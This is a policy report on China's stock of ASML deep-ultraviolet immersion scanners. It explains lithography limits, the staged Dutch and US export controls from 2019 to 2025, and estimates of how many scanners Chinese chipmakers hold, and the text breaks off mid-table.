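# China's stock of DUV lithography tools and what it means for advanced chip output

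## How lithography limits the chips a factory can make

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that uses light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nm in the machines discussed here. The best DUV machines are immersion scanners, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer features, and China has bought many of them.

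An immersion scanner cannot print the finest wires of a 7nm chip in one exposure, so SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, splits one layer's pattern over several exposures. SMIC was making and selling 7nm chips in 2022 without any EUV machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader, also made its first 7nm chips without EUV, so nobody disputes that the method works, but it uses more scanner time and spoils more chips. The Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese-owned factories had imported about 343 immersion scanners by early 2026. Tom's Hardware, in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, found the total plausible but doubted some of the detail. It is unclear how many good AI chips a few hundred older scanners can produce.

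In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, according to IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026). Nobody had published evidence for the suspicion by late July, when Gilli, Gilli and colleagues wrote *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (2026). Reuters had also reported, in December 2025, that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers, though a prototype is a long way from a machine that prints chips for sale.

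### The companies and the licensing authorities

ASML sells every EUV machine and about 90% of the world's immersion scanners, 131 of them in 2025. Japan's Nikon is the only other established maker of immersion scanners. Nicholas Brown, a co-founder of CTS, told ChinaTalk in *The Lithography Lever* that a DUV machine costs $60–80 million. An EUV machine costs about $180 million, and the newest version roughly $380 million. China's own lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), sells only older types and some DUV tools, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts*. Chinese-built immersion scanners are only now leaving the prototype stage.

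SMIC is a foundry, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design. Its main customer is Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips. Two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, also buy immersion scanners. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, and YMTC makes flash memory for storage. Their scanners count towards the 343 even though they print no AI processors. CXMT still matters for AI because most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM.

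Two governments decide what these firms can buy. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports directly. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has some jurisdiction over Dutch machines because they contain American parts, including light sources from Cymer, ASML's Californian subsidiary. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a US House committee that the same immersion scanner can make both 28nm chips, an old and widely used generation that the controls don't restrict, and 7nm chips, which the controls are meant to stop. Inspecting a scanner therefore tells officials in either government very little about which chips its owner will make with it.

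### What a scanner does

*Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*, in The Economist, compares a lithography machine to an old slide projector. Light passes through a plate that carries the pattern, called the mask, and a lens focuses the pattern on a silicon wafer 300 mm across. The lens shrinks the pattern fourfold, whereas a projector enlarges it. Each exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, so the machine moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy beside the first, until copies cover the wafer. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* product page lists a rate of 330 wafers an hour, or about one every eleven seconds. The 1980Fi and the older 1980Di make up the NXT:1980i family, which accounts for about 270 of the 343 scanners in the CTS estimate.

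Exposure comes in the middle of a longer cycle, which Hacker's *How ASML took over the world* describes. The factory first coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that softens where light strikes it. After exposure, it washes the soft parts away, and an etching machine carves the uncovered silicon with charged gas. Later steps fill the grooves with metal. Then the factory applies fresh photoresist and starts the next layer. The Economist reports that a leading-edge processor has more than 70 layers, with over 100 kilometres of wiring between them. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, a modern 7nm logic chip (a processor, as opposed to memory) needs more than 80 lithography steps.

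Only some of those steps are hard, because the transistors at the bottom and the first wires above them have the finest features, and the wiring gets coarser towards the top. Factories therefore save their best scanners for the few critical layers and print the rest on cheaper ones. Factories that own EUV machines do the same, as Semiconductor Engineering reports in *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter*. ASML markets the 1980Fi for "mid-critical" layers, the ones just above the transistors. Chinese chipmakers have no EUV machines and, by CTS's count, fewer than thirty immersion scanners better than the 1980i, so any large expansion of their 7nm output has to use the 1980 family for critical layers as well.

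### The resolution formula

Engineers measure how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. Half the pitch is roughly the width of one line. When a scanner's maker quotes a "resolution", it means the smallest half-pitch the machine can print in a single exposure. The rule that governs it is the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

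ASML defines NA, the numerical aperture, as a measure of how much light the optics can collect. The coefficient k1 depends on many details of the manufacturing process, such as the shape of the light source and the quality of the photoresist. Better engineering lowers k1, but not below 0.25.

That floor follows from how a lens forms an image. Fine parallel lines on a mask split the light into separate beams, and finer lines spread neighbouring beams further apart. The lens can reproduce the lines on the wafer only if it collects at least two of these beams. The finest lines it can reproduce are those whose neighbouring beams enter at opposite edges of the lens. The sines of the two beams' angles then differ by 2 × NA, and this difference equals the wavelength divided by the pitch. The smallest possible pitch is therefore wavelength / (2 × NA), and half of that is 0.25 × wavelength / NA.

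Putting water between the lens and the wafer raises a scanner's numerical aperture (NA), which is the sine of the steepest angle at which light reaches the wafer multiplied by the refractive index of the last medium the light crosses. A sine cannot exceed 1 and the index of air is 1, so a dry scanner, which has only air below its lens, must have an NA below 1. The dry 193 nm machine on ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:1460K* page has an NA of 0.93 and prints 65 nm features. Older dry machines use 248 nm light and print coarser features. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 at 193 nm, which lets the optics reach an NA of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*.

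For an immersion scanner with a k1 of 0.27, the formula gives a resolution of 0.27 × 193 / 1.35, or 38.6 nm. ASML rates the 1980Di at 38 nm in *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, which requires a k1 just under 0.27. That rating assumes a two-spot light source, which suits lines running in one direction; with a four-spot source, the resolution is 40 nm. At the theoretical minimum k1 of 0.25, it would be 35.7 nm, so the machine already works within about 2 nm of the limit for its wavelength and lens. The newer immersion models that ASML is not allowed to ship to China have the same 38 nm resolution, but they line up one exposure with another more accurately.

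EUV cuts the wavelength by a factor of 14. Nearly all materials absorb EUV light, so the machine has to use mirrors in a vacuum where a DUV machine uses lenses. The standard machine's NA is only 0.33, but the shorter wavelength more than makes up for that. Environmental Expert's *Model TWINSCAN NXE*, a copy of ASML's specification, lists a resolution of 13 nm for the standard machine, and ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* page lists 8 nm for the newest "high-NA" type. The last two columns below follow from the formula.

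| Machine type | Wavelength | NA | Rated resolution | k1 at that rating | Floor at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 65 nm | 0.31 | 52 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 38 nm | 0.27 | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm | 0.32 | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm | 0.33 | 6 nm |

### What "7nm" means

Chip processes, or nodes, have names such as 7nm and 5nm that once referred to a physical dimension but are now mostly marketing. The pitch of the finest wires is a better guide. SemiAnalysis's *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* lists TSMC's minimum metal pitch as 64 nm for its 16nm process, 40 nm for 7nm and 28 nm for 5nm, which gives half-pitches of 32, 20 and 14 nm. "7nm-class" describes any process about as dense as TSMC's 7nm. SMIC calls its 7nm-class process N+2 and used it to make Huawei's flagship phone chip of 2023,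 according to SemiAnalysis's *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*.

To print a 20 nm half-pitch in one immersion exposure, a factory would need a k1 of 0.14, which is physically impossible. With EUV it would need 0.49, which is comfortably achievable. Even the 16nm process, with a half-pitch of 32 nm, is beyond a single immersion exposure. These limits apply to one exposure, so a chipmaker can print finer patterns by using several. How much finer depends on cost as well as physics. SemiAnalysis calculates that even dry 193 nm scanners could reach a 40 nm pitch if the factory divided the pattern finely enough, though at a higher cost than with immersion.

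### Overlay, passes and wafers

When a layer needs more than one exposure, overlay becomes more critical than resolution. Overlay is the accuracy, in nanometres, with which one exposure lines up with an earlier one. Suppose a factory prints every second wire in a first exposure and the wires between them in a second, with wires and gaps all 20 nm wide. If the second exposure lands 2.5 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm, and the wires on either side of the narrower gaps are more likely to short-circuit. ASML rates the 1980Di's overlay at 1.6 nm or better when the same machine makes both exposures and holds the wafer on the same chuck. The figure is 2.5 nm when different machines make them. To get the better overlay, a factory must send each wafer back to the scanner it came from, which makes the production line harder to schedule. For comparison, SemiAnalysis gives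 an overlay of 100 nm for an upgraded version of Nikon's first DUV machine, which dates from 1988.

Extra exposures also take up scanner time. Each exposure of a wafer is called a pass, and a scanner can make only a limited number of passes a year. Fedasiuk and Torres put the theoretical ceiling at 2.4 million, or 275 wafers an hour all year. ASML reports in *DUV lithography systems* that its latest immersion machines have processed more than 6,000 wafers in a day, which would be about 2.2 million over a year at that rate. These are upper bounds because real factories lose time to maintenance and to wafers that arrive late from the previous step.

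Factories usually state their capacity in wafers per month, meaning the number of 300 mm wafers they can start. The same scanners can process fewer 7nm wafers than 28nm wafers in a month, because each 7nm wafer needs many more immersion passes. A wafers-per-month figure for SMIC therefore means little without the process node.

At the end, workers cut the wafer into individual pieces of silicon called dies. The exposure rectangle of 26 by 33 mm limits a die to 858 square millimetres, and the largest AI processors are close to that limit. A wafer has the area of 82 such dies, but only about 60 fit because it is round. Hundreds of small phone chips fit on the same wafer. Yield, the share of dies that work, tends to be lower for large dies because each is more likely to contain a fatal defect.

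### From scanners to AI chips

These quantities form a chain:

working dies per year = scanners × passes per scanner per year ÷ immersion passes per wafer × dies per wafer × yield

A finished AI chip is a package that holds one or more of those dies, usually with HBM beside them. The terms multiply, so their errors compound. An analyst who overestimates just four terms by 50% each gets an answer about five times too high, which largely explains why published estimates of China's output differ so widely.

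The result is also an upper limit on output. Brown and his CTS colleagues modelled what he calls China's lithography-bounded capacity. He assumed that Chinese firms will eventually make enough of the other equipment, such as etching and thin-film deposition machines, and he expects lithography to be the last tool they master. Fedasiuk and Torres list memory and packaging as separate bottlenecks, and a shortage of either would keep good dies from becoming finished products. Actual output can fall well below what the scanners allow. To exceed that limit, Huawei would need dies from elsewhere, such as the TSMC-made stock behind most of its 2025 AI chips. The number of scanners, the first term in the calculation, depended on what the Dutch and American governments allowed ASML to ship and when they changed those rules.

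## How the export rules arrived in stages and left time to buy

The Dutch and US governments restricted ASML's scanners a few models at a time. They started with EUV scanners in 2019 and added the newest immersion scanners in 2023. At the end of that year they also restricted the older NXT:1980i, but only for certain factories. They published most rules weeks or months before enforcing them, and Chinese chipmakers kept taking deliveries in the meantime.

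| Rule | Announced | In force | Scanners covered | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch EUV refusal | – | July 2019 | EUV | No EUV machines for anyone in China |
| US rule | 7 October 2022 | October 2022 | None by name | No US tools or staff for advanced factories without a licence |
| Japanese rule | 31 March 2023 | July 2023 | Lithography machines, among 23 categories of equipment | Licence needed, as for every destination |
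| Dutch rule | 8 March 2023 (text 30 June) | 1 September 2023 | NXT:2000i and newer | Licensed deliveries until the end of 2023, then refusals |
| US rule | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | NXT:1970i and 1980i | Refusals for a handful of advanced factories |
| Dutch extension | 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | NXT:1970i and 1980i | Dutch licence instead of a US one, case by case |
| US rule | 2 December 2024 | Same day, parts on 31 December | None from ASML, which was exempt | More Chinese factories on the US list |
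| Dutch extension | 15 January 2025 | 1 April 2025 | Upgrades that speed up any of the immersion models above | Licence needed for the upgrade |
| EU list | 8 September 2025 | 15 November 2025 | NXT:2000i and newer | No practical change |

### Before 2023 the rules left DUV scanners out

American policy had long been to let China buy older chipmaking equipment and to keep the newest for allies. A 2002 US government review described this approach, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In line with that policy, US officials persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel the licence for shipping EUV equipment to SMIC.

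In December 2020 the US Commerce Department added SMIC to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The restriction on SMIC covered items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below. That wording covers EUV machines but doesn't clearly cover immersion scanners, which also print 28nm chips.

The rules of 7 October 2022 went much further, applying some controls to all of China and limiting what American citizens could do for its advanced factories. The new equipment list covered machines that deposit thin films but did not include scanners. BIS revised the list a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). US law also applies to a foreign-made product only when its American content passes a threshold, normally 25%. SemiAnalysis quoted ASML as saying that its machines contained little US technology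 and that it could keep shipping everything except EUV from the Netherlands.

American toolmakers had no such freedom, and they complained that customers would buy elsewhere. Clete Willems, a trade lawyer, told a US House committee on 7 February 2023 that Washington should have coordinated the rule better with its allies. He said Dutch and Japanese companies had made statements suggesting the rule would help their business in China, according to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*.

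### The Dutch rule of 2023 and its four extra months

The US, the Netherlands and Japan reached a verbal understanding on lithography equipment in January 2023. SemiAnalysis expected it to cover immersion scanners and little other lithography equipment. TechHQ's *Chip war* (2023) noted that neither Japan nor the Netherlands published any follow-up until March.

On 8 March the Dutch trade minister wrote to parliament that the government would restrict the "most advanced" equipment, without naming a machine. The same day, ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later models, and that less advanced immersion scanners served makers of older-generation chips well. Chinese buyers therefore had public notice of the likely cut-off 177 days before it took effect. Japan announced its own controls on 31 March, according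 to National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* (2023), and applied them from July. They matter less here because Nikon sells few immersion scanners.

The Dutch government gazette, the Staatscourant, printed the full order on 30 June as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). Under the order an exporter needs a licence for a DUV scanner that meets two conditions:

- a resolution of 45 nm or finer, calculated from the Rayleigh formula with k1 at 0.25
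- an overlay of 1.50 nm or better, measured on the same machine and the same chuck

All of ASML's immersion scanners meet the first condition and its dry ones do not, so overlay alone determines which immersion models the rule covers. The NXT:1980Di, with an overlay of 1.6 nm, fell outside the rule by 0.1 nm. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) points out that SMIC, TSMC and Intel all used the 1980i for their 7nm processes.

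The order took effect on 1 September 2023, but deliveries of the restricted models continued. The Dutch government had licensed ASML to ship the NXT:2000i and its successors to China until the end of the year so that it could fulfil existing contracts, according to TMTPost's *ASML* (2023). Asia Times (2024) described this as a postponement of the rule to 1 January 2024. The rule was already in force, but for Chinese chipmakers waiting for scanners, the licence had the same practical effect as a postponement.

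The Dutch government cut this period slightly short by partly revoking ASML's export licence for the NXT:2050i and 2100i. ASML disclosed this in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated 1 January, and said it affected a small number of customers in China. Bloomberg reported, according to Asia Times, that US officials had asked ASML some weeks earlier to halt some scheduled shipments. ASML's statement came almost fifteen months after the US rules of October 2022.

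### How the NXT:1980i came under control

BIS closed part of the 0.1 nm gap on 17 October 2023. Its revised rule covered immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, including the NXT:1980i and the older 1970i. BIS also cut the American-content threshold for this class from 25% to zero, so a single US component was enough to bring a machine built in the Netherlands under the rule. Patel and colleagues judged that ASML would need many years to redesign its machines without the American technology.

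The zero threshold applied only to scanners going to factories that make advanced chips, which for logic means roughly 16nm and below. It also stopped applying if the exporting country put the scanner on its own control list, which the Netherlands had not yet done.

The rule took effect on 17 November. In January 2024 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, described the expected effect of the two governments' rules for the year. ASML expected no licences to ship the NXT:2000i and newer models to China, and it expected "a handful of fabs" (chip factories) to be refused the 1970i and 1980i. Dassen put the effect at 10–15% of ASML's sales in China, Reuters (2024) reported. Those sales had been just over €6.4 billion in 2023, so the forecast implied a loss of about €640–960 million, or 3–4% of ASML's worldwide sales. That is the price of about 9 to 17 scanners, at the $60–80 million that Brown quotes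 for a DUV machine. The forecast came from ASML, which had investors to reassure, but it implied that 85–90% of the company's Chinese business lay outside the new curbs.

The Dutch government listed the 1970i and 1980i on 6 September 2024, with effect from the next day. This was a wide extension on paper, because exporters now needed a licence to send either model anywhere outside the EU, whatever chips the buyer made. Its main practical effect was that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called this "a technical change" with no effect on its financial outlook.

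Existing licences stayed valid. The ministry expected nine applications at first and then five a year, according to the explanatory note to the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024). The number of machines is hard to infer from these figures because one licence can cover several customers, as ASML's licence for the 2050i and 2100i did.

On 2 December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List and placed special restrictions on foreign-made products for sixteen entries on the list, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The same package restricted HBM after a delay of about a month. The package exempted ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The US Commerce Secretary said the controls needed allies' support to be effective, Euronews (2024)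 reported. ASML (2024) said that the newly listed factories might lose access to its immersion scanners if the Dutch authorities reached a similar security assessment. Because of the transfer of authority three months earlier, Washington could add a Chinese factory to its list without stopping that factory from buying a 1980i.

Two later changes left this arrangement in place. Since 1 April 2025, the Dutch have also required a licence for equipment that raises a controlled scanner's throughput by 1% or more, and for certain measuring tools and mask-design software, under the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). In November 2025, the NXT:2000i class moved to the EU's common list of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The 1970i and 1980i stayed on the Dutch national list, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling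 van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), so a Dutch minister can still change the rules for them by order. The MATCH Act, a US bill that would press allies to tighten their controls further, was still before Congress on 22 July 2026, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026).

### Why the governments license the 1980i by buyer

Licensing authorities refuse exports of the NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners to all of China, but their decision on the 1980i depends on the factory. China therefore treats the two classes as very different purchases.

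The main argument for this is that the 1980i has a large legitimate market. BIS wrote that it wanted "a scalpel approach" that hindered China's military modernisation without disrupting ordinary trade. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Reuters that China's demand for older equipment was unsurprising given its electric car and solar industries, which rely on imports for the many older-generation chips they need.

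Money also influenced the rules. China supplied 29% of ASML's sales in 2023, second only to Taiwan. Blocking 1980i sales to all of China would have cost ASML far more than the 10–15% it forecast, and the US needed Dutch cooperation. American companies had also warned BIS that controls that allies did not adopt would push foreign suppliers to remove US parts from their products.

The EU draws up the common list of dual-use goods, and a member state can add to it on its own only for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government therefore justified its order by military applications and set technical thresholds. *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) describes the order as country-neutral. An exporter must name the recipient and the end user, and customs can ask for a declaration of what the machine is for.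 When the 1980i was added, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stressed that the government would judge applications case by case and that the measure was "not an export ban".

This legal basis doesn't explain the leniency towards the 1980i, though. The rule for the NXT:2000i is also country-neutral, and ASML expected it to lead to refusals for every customer in China. The Dutch could treat the 1980i the same way under the same law, but have chosen not to.

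Patel and colleagues thought the line was much too lenient. They wrote that the US rule of October 2023 stopped SMIC from receiving the 1980i only at SN1 and SN2, the factories where it made its 7nm chips, so its other factories could keep buying it. They said a company could also build and equip a factory for older chips and then switch it to advanced ones, and gave the memory maker CXMT as an example. A company could also move the machines to another factory. TrendForce also describes how a group can buy tools through a factory that is not on any list and then reassign them internally.

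A commenter on the 2022 rules had already raised a version of this objection. The commenter doubted that the US could control equipment once it was in China, since a chipmaker could resell a whole production line to a military supplier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that such transfers already needed a licence, that equipment makers usually had staff on site, and that some licences required Chinese import certificates, which help officials spot diversion. These checks depend on the supplier's engineers noticing a change of use, or on the Chinese government cooperating. Neither looks reliable, particularly when the same scanner makes both kinds of chip. However, Patel and colleagues argue from opportunity and motive, and did not identify any scanner that had moved from a permitted factory to a forbidden one.

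Several companies asked BIS to publish a list of the factories that counted as advanced, warning that two exporters could investigate the same Chinese customer and reach opposite conclusions. BIS said it would add more organisations to the Entity List as it identified them, but that the list would never be complete and exporters would still have to do their own checks. A seller that is unsure about a customer therefore has to decide for itself, even though it has a commercial interest in keeping that customer.

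### Buying ahead of the next rule

The US government had said since 2022 that it would update its controls every year, and CSIS concludes that Chinese firms bought tools early to get ahead of the updates. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and of ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. CSIS takes this to mean that many of the tools had not yet been installed.

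ASML explained its record 2023 differently. Dassen said that Chinese customers had placed many of the orders by the end of 2022, and that ASML could fill them because other customers had put off theirs, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024). He also said that most of the machines went to factories for older and mid-range chips. The two explanations are compatible, since free delivery slots explain how ASML could ship so much in 2023, and fear of future controls would explain why Chinese firms wanted so much while the rest of the industry was cutting back. Because many orders were already in place by the end of 2022, each month of delay before enforcement let ASML deliver more of those machines.

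China's share of ASML's revenue reached 46% in the third quarter of 2023, when the first Dutch rule took effect. Chinese buying continued after the later rules. In December 2024 ASML expected China to provide around 20% of its 2025 sales, but TrendForce puts the actual share at about 33%.

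## How many scanners China has and who holds them

Every figure for China's fleet of scanners is an estimate, because ASML does not publish how many machines of each model went to China. It publishes the number of immersion scanners it sells worldwide each year and each country's share of its sales. China's share shows how much Chinese firms spent, but not how many scanners they bought.

The fullest estimate is the CTS figure of 343 immersion scanners, which Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan published on 26 September 2026 in *DUV Immersion Lithography*. Brown is a former US export control official, and Khan advised the White House and the Commerce Department on technology policy. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao gives the breakdown in *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*. Between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026, Chinese-owned factories imported about 270 scanners of the NXT:1980i family, 28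 more advanced ones and about 45 older ones. About 179 of the 1980i scanners arrived in two years, 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025, and they make up more than half of the 343.

Press accounts disagree about which models the 28 advanced machines are. Lianhe Zaobao and *中狂囤半導體製造設備浸潤式深紫外曝光機 美籲禁售*, an article in the US Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, describe them as NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners. Tom's Hardware lists 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i. ASML held a Dutch licence to ship the 2100i to China until about the start of 2024, so some deliveries of that model are plausible. The disagreement has little practical effect because the Dutch government now refuses exports of all three models to every buyer in China.

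### What Brown and Khan counted

Brown and Khan left out foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. That makes sense if the aim is to measure what Chinese companies could use for their own AI chips, but it makes the estimate harder to compare with ASML's accounts, because ASML's sales to China include machines for foreign-owned factories.

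They also did not subtract scanners that the owners had retired or re-exported, so 343 is the total delivered, and the number still working is lower. The difference is probably small for the 1980i, because two-thirds of those machines arrived in 2024 or later, and larger for the 45 older ones. Some scanners may also have ended up in laboratories. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) notes that Chinese engineers can learn by taking DUV machines apart, and that China's prototype EUV machine reportedly contains parts from older ASML machines. Tom's Hardware says it is unclear how many of China's more capable scanners are currently running.

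Other gaps in the count would make it too low. Brown and Khan counted only ASML's machines, but Nikon's would add very few. The AI Futures Project cites market data that give ASML 98.7% of immersion sales in 2024. If that is a share of machines rather than revenue, Nikon sold about two worldwide that year. Second-hand machines could add more. Tom's Hardware notes that used 1980Di scanners are readily available, and ASML's sales to China would not include one that a Chinese firm bought from a foreign dealer. It is unclear whether the 343 includes such purchases.

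Chinese-built scanners have added little to China's total so far. The Information, a technology news site, reported output targets of around five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*.

### Checking the count against ASML's sales

ASML's accounts allow a rough check on the figures for 2024 and 2025. The fourth column below shows the CTS estimate divided by ASML's worldwide sales of immersion scanners.

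| Period | Immersion scanners ASML sold worldwide | CTS estimate of 1980i imports by Chinese-owned factories | Implied Chinese share | China's share of ASML's total system sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 125 | – | – | 29% |
| 2024 | 129 | 90 | 70% | 41% |
| 2025 | 131 | 89 | 68% | 33% |
| Q1 2026 | – | – | – | 19% |
| Q2 2026 | – | – | – | 14% |

Brown and Khan put China's share of ASML's immersion shipments at 26% in 2022, so their estimate implies that the share more than doubled within two years. Tom's Hardware calls ASML's figures a useful check, since China was an exceptionally large customer in those years, but adds that nobody can derive the numbers 90 and 89 from them.

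The best support for a high figure in 2024 comes from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which asked ASML and four other large equipment makers for their sales data. Its report, *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), found that ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China in 2024. ASML sold 129 that year, so at least 65 went to China. The report also found that China bought most of the dry scanners in both 2023 and 2024, but it reported a majority for immersion scanners only in 2024. This suggests that at most 62 of the 125 immersion scanners sold in 2023 went to China. These figures are less precise than the CTS estimate and may include sales to foreign-owned factories, but they rest on the manufacturer's data.

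ASML's revenue offers a check on the estimate of 89 scanners for 2025. Brown and Khan estimate that Chinese firms spent more than $13 billion on the 179 scanners, or about $73 million each. At that price, the 89 scanners cost about $6.5 billion, a little under €6 billion. ASML's 2025 revenue was €32.7 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. That total includes servicing, so China's 33% share of system sales must be less than €10.8 billion. This leaves room for the 89 scanners as well as dry scanners and machines sold to foreign-owned factories. But 70 or 110 scanners would also fit, so the check shows only that the estimate is possible.

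The AI Futures Project says China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, but gives no source or method. The total of 343 covers a longer period, from 2012 to the first quarter of 2026. The CTS estimate of 179 is close to 180 only by coincidence, because it covers 2024 and 2025. The two estimates are compatible: if 90 of the AI Futures Project's 180 machines arrived in 2024, about 90 arrived in the previous three years, and Brown and Khan's figures leave 164 scanners for 2012 to 2023 and the first quarter of 2026 combined, which is enough to include those 90.

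The much larger figure of 1,400 comes from ASML's China chief, Shen Bo. Shilov quoted him in *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, shortly after the first Dutch rule took effect. Shen was counting every DUV lithography and metrology (measuring) machine that ASML had installed in China, including dry scanners and equipment that doesn't print. ASML said the 600 in the headline was a mistranslation.

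The 2026 figures suggest that Chinese buying has slowed. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, Chinese firms would buy about 22 scanners a quarter, worth roughly €1.4 billion. ASML's system sales would have to reach about €7.5 billion in the quarter for that to be 19% of them, and about €10 billion for it to be 14%. ASML's total revenue, including servicing, averaged €8.2 billion a quarter in 2025. Unless its sales jumped, Chinese firms were probably buying fewer scanners by the second quarter of 2026, and perhaps by the first. Brown's warning about China's long-run chip output is based on imports continuing at about 90 a year, which may already be out of date.

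### How much of the fleet is a stockpile

Strictly, a stockpile is the machines a company bought before it needed them because it expected a restriction. Headlines often use the word for the whole fleet, as does Brown in his interview with ChinaTalk, where China's "current stockpile" means every scanner it has. A scanner that has printed 28nm chips since 2019 is not stockpiled in the strict sense, although its owner could later use it for 7nm chips.

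Some of the buying was clearly a response to the rules. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, attributed a surge in Dutch exports to China to a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". He argued that the purchases were large enough to show up in national trade statistics, since each machine costs tens of millions of euros. Brown and Khan found that imports of the 1980i accelerated sharply after the Dutch government announced its first DUV rule in 2023. That rule left the 1980i as the best scanner most Chinese factories could still buy, and they had good reason to expect wider restrictions.

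ASML says its high shipments to China in 2024 partly cleared a backlog of orders delayed by supply shortages. This is plausible for 2024 but explains less about 2025. If the backlog had been the main cause, deliveries should have dropped once ASML had worked through it, yet the CTS estimate for 2025 is only one scanner lower. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% to 33% that year, but strong sales of EUV machines, which China cannot buy, reduce its share even when the number of scanners it receives stays the same.

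The Dutch government must have authorised nearly all of the 89 scanners that arrived in 2025, because its licence requirement already covered the 1980i by then. Either a typical licence covers many machines or ASML applied far more often than the five times a year that the trade ministry had predicted. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the government has not published its criteria for which Chinese factories may receive a 1980i. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls China's access to previous-generation equipment "unchecked" (CNAS 2025). That is too strong for a machine that needs a licence, though the number of approvals suggests the check isn't strict. A licence is also weak evidence that a buyer isn't stockpiling. Officials can ask who the buyer is and what it plans to make, but a buyer with a legitimate plan may still be ordering years early.

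Roughly 119 scanners, about a third of the fleet, could count as a stockpile in the strict sense. Chinese firms bought 179 scanners in 2024 and 2025, but would have bought only about 60 if they had kept to the 30 or so a year implied for 2021 to 2023. Some of the extra 119 came from the backlog and some went into new factories that Chinese firms would have built anyway, so the true stockpile is probably smaller. But some buyers were already hurrying in 2023, so the baseline of 30 a year may be too high, which would make the estimate of 119 too low.

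Idle machines would be more direct evidence, but little has emerged beyond toolmakers' remarks in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases. Scanners can also sit idle because other equipment is missing. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* describes a CSIS report whose industry sources said SMIC had overcome a key bottleneck in 7nm production by acquiring American deposition and other tools. If the sources are right, a shortage of other tools, not scanners, had limited SMIC's 7nm output until then, and some of its scanners may have been underused.

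An uninstalled scanner is not necessarily part of a stockpile, because a company building a new factory orders its scanners long before the building is ready, and they can arrive early. The slowdown in 2026 could mean that Chinese firms spent the year installing scanners they already had, or that Dutch officials started refusing more licences.

### Which companies hold the scanners

Neither ASML nor its Chinese customers publish how many immersion scanners each company owns, so the split between logic and memory has to come from indirect evidence. The House committee found five Chinese companies, all under US restrictions, that were among the top 30 Chinese customers of every one of the five equipment makers between 2022 and 2024:

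| Company | Main business | Year of US Entity Listing |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Logic chips for other companies | 2020 |
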